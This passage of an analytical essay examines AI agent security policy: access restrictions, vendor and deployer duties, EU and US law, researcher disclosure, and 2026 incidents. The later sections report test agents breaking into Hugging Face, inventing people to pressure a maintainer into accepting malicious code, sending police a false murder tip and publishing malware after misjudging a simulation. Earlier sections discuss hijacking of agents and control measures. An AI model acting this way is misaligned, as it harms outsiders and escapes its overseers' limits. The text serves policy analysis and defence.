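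Supporters of restrictions reply that even a few months lets defenders find and fix flaws before attackers have equally good tools. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) gives this as the reason for its programme. There is some evidence that defenders can use the time well. O’Shei (2026), in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk*, cites OpenAI's demonstration of an automated system that found and patched hundreds of vulnerabilities in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system.

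However, a patch protects nobody until people install it. Suppose defenders take one month to find a flaw, another to fix it, and five more to update most of the affected machines. That is seven months, so a six-month lead would run out before those machines were safe. The lead helps most with software that updates itself, and much less with network equipment that nobody has updated in years.

Attacks that use less capable models can also succeed less often in the meantime. The DeepSeek agent, for example, compromised no target on its own, though newer open-weight models are more capable.

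The argument about time applies mainly to software flaws. Fake dating profiles, propaganda and tools for tracking citizens don't depend on a flaw that somebody can patch, and models well behind the frontier can already produce them, so restricting the newest model does little to prevent these abuses. Vendors can still make them harder on their own services by monitoring and banning accounts.

### Privacy, unequal access and control by a few companies

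Verification requires people to give up some privacy. An independent researcher has to show Anthropic a passport or similar document, and membership normally requires the company to retain data and allow people to review automated safety flags. For security work, that data can include details of unfixed flaws, which would be valuable to a thief.

Anthropic exempts some organisations from data retention and plans to let eligible ones store the data in cloud systems they control. These arrangements are for organisations, so individual researchers have fewer options. But without records, the vendor would find it much harder to notice that a verified customer had turned to crime or had its account stolen.

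Another objection is that access is unequal. The first organisations OpenAI named in its trusted-access programme included Bank of America, Goldman Sachs, JPMorgan Chase and Cisco. O'Shei argues that programmes like this protect companies that can afford expensive contracts, while the volunteers who maintain the open-source software those companies use remain exposed to automated attacks.

The vendors have responded with money and wider eligibility. *OpenAI puts its money where its mouth is* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reports that OpenAI committed $10 million in credits in April and offered defenders $1 billion in September. Anthropic announced a $35 million fund for open-source security and accepts individual maintainers in its Defense tier. That answers part of O'Shei's objection, although credits don't give a volunteer the time to check and fix what a model finds. Individuals still can't join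 the upper tiers, and a small testing firm without recognised credentials must have been in business for at least a year.

These programmes also give a few companies a lot of influence over who can defend themselves. Anthropic considers an applicant's legal environment and the risk that a government could compel access, according to the October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*. Anthropic is more cautious about organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers. It reviews new applicants for the top tier with the US government, but existing Glasswing members join that tier without new approval for current models.

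There are good security reasons for much of this, but a hospital or power company outside the United States may depend on a decision that its own government has no part in. Anthropic also has a commercial conflict of interest, because it sells Claude Security while deciding which other companies may build security products on the same models. It does not yet accept products that let customers prompt the model directly.

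Common eligibility rules would reduce these problems. Anthropic already accepts evidence from outside bodies, such as membership of an international forum of incident response teams, accreditation for security testing, or credit for reporting a publicly catalogued flaw. Vendors could agree on which evidence suffices for each kind of work. An independent body could then check applicants once, give written reasons for refusals and hear appeals, so researchers wouldn't have to send a passport to every AI company.

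If every vendor accepted the same credential, a criminal who obtained one by fraud could use several companies' models, and one mistaken refusal could exclude a legitimate defender from all of them. Vendors could avoid some of this risk by sharing the criteria and the identity check while still deciding for themselves who gets access and monitoring their own accounts.

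## What vendors owe, and what the law requires

Anthropic and OpenAI verify customers voluntarily and could stop at any time. Most of the controls that vendors build into agents are also voluntary. Whether vendors have a moral duty to take these precautions is a separate question from whether a regulator or court can require them.

### The argument for a duty

The argument that vendors have a duty rests on five premises:

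1. Vendors can foresee that people will abuse their agents.
2. Vendors set defaults and interfaces that others cannot easily change.
3. A precaution costs less when the vendor builds it in than when every deployer adds it later.
4. Anyone who creates a risk and controls it owes precautions in proportion to it.
5. The risk from an agent grows with its authority and its capability.

If these hold, vendors owe access controls, and the controls should get stronger as agents gain authority and capability.

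"In proportion" needs a measure. In an American negligence case of 1947, the judge Learned Hand compared the burden of a precaution, B, with the probability of the harm, P, multiplied by the size of the loss, L. On this test, a party is negligent if it skips a precaution for which

B < P × L

A vendor's precaution protects all its customers, so the vendor should compare the precaution's cost (B) with the number of customers (N) times the probability (P) and size (L) of the loss each one faces. Suppose 50,000 firms use an agent that can read and send all their mail by default, and this default adds a 0.1% chance each year that a firm loses £20,000 to a hijacker. The expected loss is £20 a year per firm, which wouldn't pay for an hour of an administrator's time, so no firm has much reason to fix the problem on its own. Across all the firms, it is £1 million a year, so the vendor should build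 a narrower default if it can do so for £200,000.

The burden also includes lost work. If interruptions from the narrower default cost each firm £30 a year, the burden would rise by £1.5 million, and the precaution would no longer be worth taking. Much of the disagreement about vendors' duties is about the size of that cost.

### Objections to the duty

A vendor is still responsible for protecting its office agent, even though a fraudster who hijacks it is the one committing the crime. Tenants can likewise complain to a landlord who fits no lock on the street door, even if someone else commits the burglary. Vendors know about the risk, because they publish the rates at which attackers hijack their own models. In March 2026, Anthropic told CAISI that it expected attacks on agents to become more frequent and sophisticated as agents gained access to more valuable things. At that time, most attackers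 still earned more from phishing and ransomware.

The objection does narrow what a vendor owes to the victims of its users. A vendor that screens accounts with reasonable care has done its duty even if it misses a customer like the dating-app studio, whose instructions looked innocent, because no vendor can guarantee that screening will catch every abuser.

Deployers also share responsibility with vendors. OpenAI holds that whoever deploys an agent remains responsible for the outcome, and only the deployer knows which suppliers it pays and which folders are confidential. But a deployer can choose only from the options a vendor provides. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested more permissions than its tools needed, and the firms that accepted this request hadn't written it. Vendors therefore owe deployers narrow options and safe defaults, while deployers are responsible for what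 they enable.

Another objection is that controls make agents less useful. The trade association CCIA (2026) warned CAISI that overly prescriptive rules could hold back beneficial agents without meaningfully improving security. OpenAI observes that controls which obstruct legitimate work can push users towards less governed alternatives. Both are right about crude controls, such as constant requests for confirmation. But Claude Code's sandbox is also a control, and it saved users work by greatly reducing those requests. If a control is too burdensome to pass Hand's test, that is a reason to reject that control and look for a less burdensome one.

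A harder problem is that a vendor that tightens its defaults may lose customers to one that doesn't. Anthropic considers market incentives broadly aligned with security, since large companies and regulated industries want guarantees before they trust agents with sensitive work. But the same letter says that incentives around the tools agents connect to reward "shipping fast and connecting broadly". These can both be true, because a bank can make a vendor answer a security questionnaire, while a person who installs an agent at home can't. Where buyers can't judge security, competitive pressure is an argument for a rule that binds every vendor, so that none loses customers by tightening its defaults first.

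According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agent Systems*, a roundup of the comments to CAISI, the App Association warned that guidance would lock out small developers if it assumed the resources of the largest companies. A volunteer project can't staff a team to watch for abuse around the clock, but it can ship with a sandbox switched on and keep passwords out of plain text files, which OpenClaw failed to do. Having less money and fewer people reduces a small project's duty to what it can afford and control, but doesn't eliminate it.

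A more capable model may raise the risk or lower it. Newer models often resist hijacking better, but attackers get better models too. Gemini 4 Argon held out against weaker attackers but was vulnerable to copies of itself. A more capable agent may also find actions that systems accept by mistake, as in the gym booking. Authority is a firmer basis for controls than capability, because a higher payment limit always raises the possible loss, and Anthropic ties the amount of protection to what an agent can reach. When a model becomes more capable, the vendor owes a new round of tests, and stronger controls if the tests show a need for them.

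### A mailbox, a sandbox and a free framework

Suppose a vendor ships an agent that can read, send and delete everything in a clerk's mailbox as soon as the clerk connects it, and a hijacker has the agent email out five years of correspondence. The vendor has failed in its duty, because it could have started with read access and let the clerk turn on sending to chosen addresses. People click through most of the requests software shows them, so a warning on the set-up screen is a weak defence. If the agent had started with narrow access and the clerk's firm had knowingly granted full access, most of the responsibility would fall on the firm.

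In another firm, a developer switches off a coding agent's sandbox because it blocks a connection to an internal server. A web page later hijacks the agent, which deletes files across the developer's machine. The firm is mainly responsible because it removed a safe default, but the vendor is still responsible for the choices it offered. The vendor met that responsibility if the developer could have allowed that one server and kept the rest of the sandbox, but if the only options were "on" and "off", it made switching the sandbox off likely. The vendor should also let the firm's administrators lock the setting.

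The maintainers of a free agent framework with no user accounts never learn who uses it, so they can't verify users, notice misuse or ban criminals, and they have no duty to. But they control the code that everyone downloads. LangGraph, CrewAI and AutoGen confined nothing by default when Dantuluri and Sundi examined them, and their maintainers can change that. They also owe users prompt fixes for known flaws, as far as their time allows, and a plain statement of what the framework does not protect against. A company that builds the framework into a paid service, with accounts and stored credentials, gains the control that the maintainers lack and takes on the duties that come with it.

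### How OpenAI divides responsibility

OpenAI assigns responsibility according to who runs each part of the system. When the vendor operates the agent platform, it secures the service, isolates customers from one another and protects any credentials it stores. The enterprise customer decides who may use the agent, which data it may reach, how much authority to delegate and when to require approval. A customer that runs the agent on its own systems is also responsible for the runtime, credentials and access controls, while the vendor runs the model and handles the data sent to it. In mixed arrangements, the customer remains responsible for any connector it manages, even when the vendor's agent calls it.

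This division assigns responsibility to the same party as the argument from control when a firm switches off a sandbox on its own machines, but to a different party in the mailbox case. OpenAI makes the enterprise responsible for constraining, configuring and validating the access it grants, so thousands of customers would each have to correct the same bad default. That favors OpenAI, which sells agents. A better division would make the vendor responsible for whatever an agent can do with its default settings.

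*Securing Agentic AI*, a 2025 discussion paper from Singapore, notes that no single party can guarantee the security of an agent whose model, platform and data come from different companies. It recommends that vendors tell buyers about the risks in an agent's workflow, and that buyers write audit trails, human oversight and liability into their contracts. Large companies can negotiate those terms, but small firms that accept a vendor's standard contract usually can't, so they depend more on the vendor's defaults.

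### What six security agencies ask for

On 1 May 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners, six agencies from the five countries of the Five Eyes intelligence alliance, published guidance on agents. The guidance addresses developers, vendors and operators separately. By "operator" it means roughly a deployer, and one company may be both developer and vendor.

| Stage | Mainly addressed to | Requests that affect an agent's access |
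|---|---|---|
| Design | Developers | Give each agent its own identity and keys; let people interrupt, approve and reverse its work; stop an agent approved for low-risk tasks from moving on to riskier ones |
| Development | Developers and vendors | Restrict tools to an approved list; stop agents from changing their own privileges; log actions by default; provide a way to return to an earlier version |
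| Deployment | Vendors and operators | Begin with little access and widen it in stages; make an agent stop and ask a person when it is uncertain; deny agents write access to logs |
| Operation | Vendors and operators | Require fresh proof of identity before each privileged call; issue credentials for high-impact actions only when needed; let designers or operators decide which actions need approval, never the agent |

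Several of these requests address the agencies' own hypothetical cases. An update agent without write access to logs could not delete them for a malicious insider, no matter how the insider phrased the request. The agencies also want organisations to hold any request to delete logs until a person approves it.

The agencies are more willing than the vendors to give up usefulness for security. Until standards and tests mature, they want organisations to put "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. Anthropic prefers to balance security against innovation, and warns that too much restriction also does harm. The vendor has a commercial reason to care about work lost to restrictions, while a security agency receives little blame for it. The agencies' priorities make sense for the office agent's payments and disclosures, which are hard to reverse, but less sense for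 a draft report that the clerk will read anyway.

The guidance lists dozens of practices without ranking them by cost or benefit. *Securing Agentic AI* had already described this problem in other frameworks, which make so many recommendations that security teams struggle to tell which ones apply to them. A small deployer, for example, would have to work out alone that limiting whom an agent can pay matters more to its accounts department than having redundant agents check each other's outputs.

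### What commenters told CAISI

In a May 2026 report, Riggs and colleagues summarised the comments CAISI had received. Commenters widely agreed that agents present new security threats and that security worries are holding back adoption. They wanted the government to provide practical guidance, help organisations share information and promote standards.

Among the more than 80 substantive comments the Technology Policy Institute counted, the most common position was that the government should extend its existing security frameworks instead of building a new regime for agents. The most frequently recommended set of protections was least privilege, isolation and controls on running agents. Perplexity, CrowdStrike and others argued for at least one deterministic check outside the model, which ordinary code would apply the same way every time. TechNet (2026), a trade association, wanted to combine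 such checks with defences that use AI, because even well-designed systems will meet new kinds of attack.

The commenters agreed much less about whether access controls should be mandatory. Trade associations, including CCIA and TechNet, asked for voluntary guidance. The comments don't measure opinion in general, because the commenters chose to write in and many sell agents or security products. Companies that sell access controls gain if everyone adopts them. Still, vendors of agents also recommended limits on their own products, so it would be hard for them to argue later that least privilege was unreasonable to expect.

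American guidance defines a security incident as an event that happens "without lawful authority". Anthropic and Microsoft both pointed out that this doesn't fit an authorised agent that causes harm. Anthropic gives the example of an agent with no email access that relays a message by editing the description of a calendar invitation. The user had granted access to the calendar, and no attack took place. If a vendor's reporting duties depend on this definition, it may never have to report such a case.

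### Evidence before wider authority

Progressive deployment means giving an agent little authority at first and adding more as evidence grows that it is safe. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend evaluating agents continuously, which can also lead a deployer to take authority away. OpenAI advises security teams to write down how an agent could fail or be abused, and which sensitive actions will need approval, before they extend its reach. *Securing Agentic AI* drew on a survey of government agencies and companies, which suggested that many agents start with read-only access and gain narrow write permissions later.

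Vendors can stage a release in the same way. Anthropic first gave its browser agent, Claude in Chrome, to roughly a thousand Max plan subscribers. It used what it learned to build safeguards before opening the product to all paying users.

The office agent could start by reading invoices and drafting a list of payments for the clerk. After a successful trial, the firm might let it pay approved suppliers up to £2,000, and later up to £10,000. A simple statistical rule shows how much evidence each step would take. If an agent completes n representative, independent tasks without a failure, its failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. If a failure could cost at most L, and the firm will accept an expected loss of t per payment, then it needs

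n ≥ 3L / t

If t is £2, a £2,000 limit requires 3,000 payments without a failure, and a £10,000 limit requires 15,000. A firm that pays 100 invoices a week would need 30 weeks to justify the lower limit and almost three years to justify the higher one. The firm may reasonably choose to keep requiring the finance manager's approval for large payments instead. A vendor can collect evidence much faster by combining results from many customers, if they use the agent in similar ways.

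A clean record on ordinary invoices is weak evidence that an agent will resist fraud, because an attacker chooses the invoice most likely to work. So the firm or the vendor also has to test the agent with planted instructions. When the vendor replaces the model, much of the old evidence no longer applies, so an agent that earned its £10,000 limit under the old model should not automatically keep it.

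### What vendors disclose

Deployers can follow this approach only if vendors disclose what they have tested. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) recorded what the developers of 30 prominent agents had made public by 31 December 2025. Eight of the fields for each agent concerned safety, evaluation and social impact, and the researchers found no public information for 135 of these 240 fields (56%).

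Safety fields were empty 66% of the time for business workflow agents, 60% for browser agents and 44% for chat products. Claude Code had information in all eight fields, while the agents from Manus and Moonshot AI each had information in one. The researchers found documentation of a sandbox or virtual machine for nine agents. They found no documented way to stop four agents that run autonomously.

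Only four of the 30 agents had safety evaluations of the agent itself: ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use. Others relied at best on tests of the underlying model. Those tests can show how often the model refuses a harmful request, but not what the finished agent can reach through its tools or whether its approval step works. According to the AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, the four were among 13 agents that operated at the highest levels of autonomy, and the other nine had no such evaluation.

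An empty field doesn't prove that a control is missing. Staufer and colleagues wrote "None found" when they found no public information, and "None" only when they could confirm that something was absent. They didn't test the agents. A vendor may have run careful tests and published nothing, or may share the results with customers under contract. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct their entries, which makes it less likely that public documents were overlooked, but only 23% responded, and four of the 30 gave substantive comments. The figures are also nearly a year old, and vendors may have published more since.

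A complete entry doesn't guarantee that an agent is safe, either. Claude Code had the most complete entry in the index, yet a researcher later hijacked it through a web page.

The index is stronger evidence about what deployers can know. Staufer and colleagues describe HubSpot's Breeze, which companies use to build their own agents. Breeze requires approval for actions by default, though agents that start automatically can run without it. HubSpot leaves most agent-specific safeguards to the customer. It can't anticipate every use, but customers must choose those safeguards without being able to inspect the model. A vendor that makes customers responsible for setting permissions should therefore give them enough information to set them well. Staufer and colleagues conclude that voluntary reporting is insufficient and that governments may need to require standardized reporting.

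### European law

The agencies' guidance and the comments to CAISI do not bind vendors, but some European law does. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) sets security requirements for products with digital elements, which, according to Addleshaw Goddard's *CRA reporting obligations*, include software and the remote data processing that belongs to it. The Act would therefore cover an agent that people install on their computers, along with its cloud service. It is less clear whether the Act covers an agent that people use only through a website.

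The Act's main requirements apply from 11 December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to ship products with a secure default configuration and protect them against unauthorised access, for example with authentication and access management. The Act doesn't mention mailboxes or payees, but a vendor would find it hard to defend full mailbox access as a secure default. These requirements are the closest current law comes to the duty to provide safe defaults.

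According to the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* page, manufacturers have had to report severe incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting since 11 September 2026. They must give an early warning within 24 hours of learning of the incident or exploitation, and a full notification within 72 hours. Faegre Drinker's *September 2026 EU compliance deadlines for connected product manufacturers* notes that the reporting duty covers products already on the market, and that severe incidents include those that could damage a product's ability to protect sensitive data or functions.

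If attackers used a flaw in an agent to steal its users' mail, the vendor would probably have to report it. It is less clear whether a model's general tendency to follow planted instructions counts as a vulnerability. The final report on an exploited vulnerability is due 14 days after a corrective measure becomes available, but vendors may never be able to fully correct prompt injection. An agent that does harm within its permissions, such as one that relays a message through a calendar, may not trigger a report.

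The new Product Liability Directive makes manufacturers liable to compensate for harm from defective products, regardless of fault, and extends this to AI and other software, according to Inside Privacy. Reed Smith's *EU Product Liability Directive* (2026) gives 9 December 2026 as the deadline for member states to put the directive into national law. The directive covers products placed on the market after 8 December. By late summer, three of the 27 states had finished and twelve had drafts.

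The directive doesn't list access controls, but their absence could help show that an agent was defective. According to Genorma's *Reinforced role of European standards*, a warning isn't enough to make an otherwise defective product safe, which weakens a vendor's defence that it told users about the agent's broad default access. A manufacturer could also be liable if missing security updates cause damage, according to the Cyber Resilience Act's recital on liability, reproduced in Prighter's *Recital 31*. When a defect and a third party's act, such as a criminal's attack, together cause damage, the directive doesn't reduce what the manufacturer owes the victim.

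Proof may also become easier. Reed Smith explains that courts can order companies to disclose evidence in an understandable form, and can presume a defect when technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Both powers would help someone who can't reconstruct why an agent acted as it did.

But only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage and the loss of personal data files. Purely financial losses and breaches of privacy don't qualify by themselves. The firm whose office agent paid a fraudster £1,900 would therefore have no claim, though a person whose agent erased years of family photographs might.

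Both laws exempt free software supplied outside commercial activity, so the volunteers behind a free framework would normally have no duties under them. A company that sells a product built on the framework would be responsible for that product. The Cyber Resilience Act places lighter duties on organisations that give sustained support to open-source software meant for commercial use.

The EU's AI Act applies its strictest requirements to uses it classes as high-risk, such as screening job applicants. Vendors of systems for these uses must build in logging, let a person intervene or stop the system, and make the system resist outsiders who try to alter its use or output. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) reports that an amendment postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. An agent that pays invoices would probably not be high-risk,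 so the Act would require little of its access controls. Makers of the most powerful general-purpose models already have duties to test and secure them, but these concern the model more than the permissions a deployer gives an agent.

### Bills and an inquiry in the United States

Members of Congress had put forward three major proposals on frontier AI by 4 December 2026, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026). None is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations and let the government block dangerous models. The provisions Transformer describes could influence an agent's permissions but would not set them directly.

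| Proposal | Distinctive provision | Likely effect on agents' access controls |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act, revised version | No binding federal safety standards | Little, unless evaluations examine the controls |
| MONITOR Act | Approval before the release of an advanced model | The regulator could consider the controls before it approves a release |
| SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft | Developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties | A financial reason to limit what agents can do to strangers |

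The draft SAFE AI Act comes closest to covering a case like the cancelled gym reservation. Its liability provisions would give developers a reason to make agents ask before changing anything that belongs to someone else. They would do less about users who direct agents to do harm, since those actions are intended. Most of the Act's measures would take effect after 18 months.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, can act without a new law. CBS News's *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (October 2026) reports that the agency is investigating possible consumer protection violations at both companies. It has reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later in October, it demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives, according to Axios.

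The FTC is investigating under its power over unfair or deceptive practices. An investigation doesn't establish that a company broke the law, and this one hasn't yet set any rule for access controls. A vendor could face a deception claim if it advertises that its agent requests approval before every purchase and the agent doesn't. To prove unfairness, the FTC would have to show a substantial injury that consumers could not reasonably avoid and that the benefits did not outweigh. Giving an agent full mailbox access by default might meet that test if users had no practical way to narrow the access.

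## What researchers owe when they build, test and publish agents

Product law and consumer protection mainly concern companies that sell agents. Researchers also build agents and release the code, publish ways to attack agents, and run capable models with their safeguards switched off. A vendor's staff often do all of this. The argument from foresight and control applies to researchers as well as vendors, but the two groups control different things.

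Researchers who release an agent's code know which permissions each function uses and which attacks the design is meant to withstand, while a deployer could learn this only by analyzing the code. Researchers who discover an attack decide who hears about it first, and can't make it secret again after publishing it. Those who test an agent choose what it can reach, watch it run and can stop it. People outside the test haven't agreed to take part and usually don't know it is happening.

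### A standard for released agents

Suppose a university group releases the code for an invoice agent like the one in the accounts department. The release should begin with a threat model, a statement of what an attacker controls and what the design trusts. The group might assume that an attacker can write anything in an incoming email but cannot alter the supplier list. A firm that lets suppliers edit their own entries would then know that the group's security results don't apply to it.

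The group should also list the permissions the agent needs and ship it with the risky ones switched off.

| What the agent does | Permission it needs | Setting on release |
|---|---|---|
| Reads invoices | Read one mail folder | On |
| Checks payees | Read the supplier list | On |
| Answers suppliers | Send mail to addresses on the supplier list | Off until the deployer turns it on |
| Pays invoices | Pay listed suppliers, up to a daily cap | Off until the deployer sets the cap |

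A list like this takes the group little work, because its members wrote the functions. It also exposes careless design, since anyone can see the mismatch if the code requests access to the whole mailbox but the list includes only one folder.

Published results should report unauthorised effects alongside completed tasks. If an agent pays 98 of 100 invoices but also pays three bills nobody owed, reporting only the 98% completion rate makes it look more reliable than it is.

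### Counting harm that did not happen

Most tests of agents record what the agent did. AgentDojo, for instance, scores completed tasks and successful attacks separately. Zhou and Zhang argue that a benchmark should also count the unauthorised effects that the agent's controls would have allowed, even if the agent never caused them.

Let O be the effects that occurred during a test, E all the effects the controls allow, and A the effects the user authorised. Everything that occurred must have been possible, so O ⊆ E, and therefore

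O ∖ A ⊆ E ∖ A

The left side is the unauthorised harm that researchers observe in a normal test. The right side is the unauthorised harm that was possible, which is at least as large and may be far larger.

Suppose two invoice agents each complete 95 of 100 tasks and do nothing wrong. One can email only the firm's suppliers and auditor, while the other can email anyone. An ordinary benchmark gives them the same score. The firm sees the difference only when an attacker finds a better attack or the vendor changes the model, after it has already chosen its agent.

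To measure E, researchers have to examine the controls themselves, since more test runs only add to O. According to Zhou and Zhang, a program can check for unauthorised effects under three conditions: the policy and tool descriptions use a simple enough logic, the descriptions never understate what a call can reach, and the agent cannot bypass the checks. Researchers can rarely inspect the code of outside services, so for these Zhou and Zhang suggest combining the published interface with sandbox trials and tracking of outgoing data, and marking any effect that remains uncertain.

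The proposed benchmark would give each task an explicit grant and separate rules for judging the recorded effects. An agent could then use any plan that stays within the grant, instead of having to copy the benchmark designer's plan. The test would also introduce problems such as a grant withdrawn halfway through a job, a service that times out, or two agents competing for the same allowance. It would distinguish forbidden requests that the controls blocked from violations that went through, because an attempt to make a forbidden payment shows a problem with the model, but a completed payment shows that the controls failed too. It would also count legitimate plans that the controls wrongly refused.

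Researchers should not reduce an agent's possible effects to one number, because permission to email anyone allows billions of distinct effects, while permission to empty a bank account might count as one. A useful report would group the possible effects by kind and give the worst loss for each. It would also give the share of tasks completed, since an agent with no permissions causes no unauthorised effects but is useless. Zhou and Zhang also want the results to include the number of approvals, the delay and the amount of computation. Their benchmark is still a proposal, but a group releasing an agent could already report which effects are possible under its own controls.

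### Disclosing an attack

Security researchers usually practise coordinated disclosure. They tell the vendor about a flaw privately, allow time for a fix, and then publish. Google's Project Zero, a team that looks for unknown flaws, normally allows 90 days. The delay protects users, and the deadline stops a vendor from ignoring the report forever.

This works less well for hijacking, because there may be no complete fix to wait for. Anthropic answered one report about Claude Code by saying the product was working as designed. The same planted text may also hijack several companies' models, as one family of attacks did in the Gray Swan competition, so a researcher who tells only one vendor leaves the others' customers exposed.

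Publishing an attack after the deadline can still help when the vendor has no fix, because firms that use the agent can remove the permission the attack relies on without waiting for a better model. Researchers should therefore say which permissions an attack needs. This is more useful to those firms than the exact wording that fooled the model.

Testing capable agents also creates disclosure duties that the tester may not have expected. OpenAI found that agents in one of its evaluations had exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software. It reported the flaw to the developer on 6 July, the day after its staff discovered the damage to OpenAI's systems.

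### PentAGI and the dispute over working tools

Researchers disagree more sharply about whether to publish tools that carry out attacks. PentAGI, for example, is a public framework for running AI agents that test a system's defences by trying to break in. Anthropic's September 2026 misuse report names PentAGI and says that such frameworks reproduce much of the software behind the 2025 espionage campaign for anyone who downloads them. It also says that every class of attacker the company investigated had adopted the same way of working.

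Defenders have good reasons to want these tools. A hospital that can't afford a professional break-in test can use them to run its own and fix what it finds. Other researchers can check a published result only if they can reproduce it. After this summer's intrusion at Hugging Face, the company's chief executive, Clem Delangue, said in OpenAI's first disclosure that AI safety will be solved "in the open, collaboratively", with broad access for every defender. The programmer Simon Willison called the incident the strongest case yet that unequal access to models hurts software security.

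However, both are arguing mainly about access to models, and Delangue's company, Hugging Face, makes its money from open ones. It needed a model that would read attack logs. A framework that automates break-ins is also useful to defenders, but it gives an attacker much more direct help.

Another common argument, that attackers would build these tools anyway, holds for state-backed groups, which have already done so. A free harness probably matters most to people who couldn't have built one, since the harness was, by Anthropic's account, the hardest part of the espionage system to build. Coding agents are making such software easier to write, so withholding a tool delays these people less than it did a year ago.

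Researchers can publish the flaw, the defence and a demonstration on a harmless target, which are usually enough for others to check the work. They can withhold the details needed to attack any chosen system until a fix is widely installed, or until withholding them no longer makes a difference.

Withdrawing a framework as well known as PentAGI would achieve little, because copies would remain and honest users would lose updates. Maintainers of such frameworks can still make them refuse targets the user hasn't listed, keep approval switched on and record what the agents do. Criminals can delete these checks, but professional testers have no reason to, and the checks would help them if an agent started to target somebody else's server.

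### Agents under test that harmed outsiders

During 2026, agents in several research tests took harmful actions against real people and organisations. The agents went beyond their assigned exercises while trying to complete them, and no one was misusing the agents. In each case, the limits on the agents' access were missing or too weak to protect outsiders.

The best-known case is the intrusion at Hugging Face, which OpenAI describes in a technical report. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced models, describes one of its own tests in its *Incident Report*. After OpenAI's disclosure prompted a search, Anthropic published *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). In October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) added milder cases, some on US government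 websites.

| Tests | Harm to outsiders | Delay | Main changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hacking evaluation | Code run on 41 Hugging Face production workers; four private code repositories downloaded; credentials and some internal data accessed | Intrusion 11–13 July; OpenAI detected suspicious activity on 19 July | Stricter controls, more monitoring, a central process for incidents |
| AISI's hacking evaluation | No real-world harm found; attempts to deceive people and spread malicious code | Activity 25–28 July; contained within about an hour of discovery | Internet access only with a stated reason; live monitoring; checks that tasks can be solved |
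| Anthropic's hacking evaluations | Four incidents of unauthorised access; several hundred rows of real data exposed in one | The earliest dates from January and came to light in August | Live monitoring that can end a test; conditions for outside testers |
| Anthropic's October review | A false murder tip to police; restrictions bypassed on real websites | Tip sent on 18 July; police complained of a two-month delay | No live internet in internal evaluations until monitoring proves reliable |

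The harm varied widely. Hugging Face suffered a serious break-in. The false tip reached the Philadelphia police, but Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that it was flagged as spam and never passed to investigators. The police still called the delay "unacceptable". Anthropic judged that the October cases had minimal real-world impact, but outsiders can't easily check that judgement because Anthropic withheld the organisations' names, at their request and to avoid exposing weaknesses.

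AISI ran its exercise 122 times on seven models and found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 runs, or about 8% of them. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of its 35, and the other five models took none. These percentages don't predict how the models behave elsewhere, because AISI had set up some of the tasks incorrectly and the runs weren't independent. Agents in later runs reused material that an earlier agent had left online.

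In the worst of those runs, the agent invented people to pressure a software maintainer into accepting malicious code, but the maintainer refused. AISI admits that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided, and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

### Warnings that nobody acted on

OpenAI had warnings well before the Hugging Face intrusion. Around 26 May, an internal team saw an agent using the internet when it shouldn't have been. On 27 June, an alert led responders to a hacking evaluation, and the on-call staff advised that it didn't need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken over an internal service. OpenAI made some repairs and resumed its hacking evaluations on 7 July, four days before the intrusion began. OpenAI concedes that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have triggered an earlier response.

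The May sighting looks clearer in hindsight than it did at the time. The decision to resume the tests is harder to excuse, because by then OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a system they were only supposed to use. The leaders of the response did not yet understand that the agents had also been communicating with one another, which suggests that the people who saw the early signs had no reliable way to warn those who could stop the tests.

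Victims can't be expected to catch what the tester misses. Hugging Face detected its intrusion and published a disclosure three days before OpenAI noticed the activity that led it to the intrusion. But when Anthropic contacted organisations its models had broken into, the two it reached hadn't noticed anything.

Reviewing records afterwards is also slow. Anthropic first searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that this search missed a fourth, which staff found while collecting records for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts, had Claude review 9.2 million of them, and found no other cases as severe. A monitor running in January might have stopped the first incident on the day it happened.

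Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out what the company now asks of outside groups that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards against hacking:

- Run the test without internet access unless it needs it, and verify the isolation before every evaluation.
- Confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent facing an impossible task is more likely to look for a way around it.
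- State which targets and actions are allowed, as instructions and not as descriptions. "You should not access the internet" remains true if someone has left a connection open. "You do not have internet access" becomes false.
- Watch the model's reasoning, actions and network traffic as it works, and end the test if it leaves the agreed scope.

Written boundaries are easy to write and worth having, but they are the weakest item on the list. In one of the incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, Mythos 5 reasoned that publishing a malicious software package would be wrong on the real internet. It then wrongly concluded that it was still in the simulation its instructions described, and published the package, which ran on 15 real systems. A model that can reason this way could also conclude that a written boundary doesn't apply, so the isolation and the monitor have to work whatever the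 model concludes.

METR has proposed that companies log all such incidents systematically and investigate the most serious in depth, according to The Decoder. It had already documented dozens more across the major AI companies. A shared record would let a laboratory learn from a near miss elsewhere. OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI have all involved METR in outside reviews, which is a good start, but they did so voluntarily.

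### Realism and the cost to small laboratories

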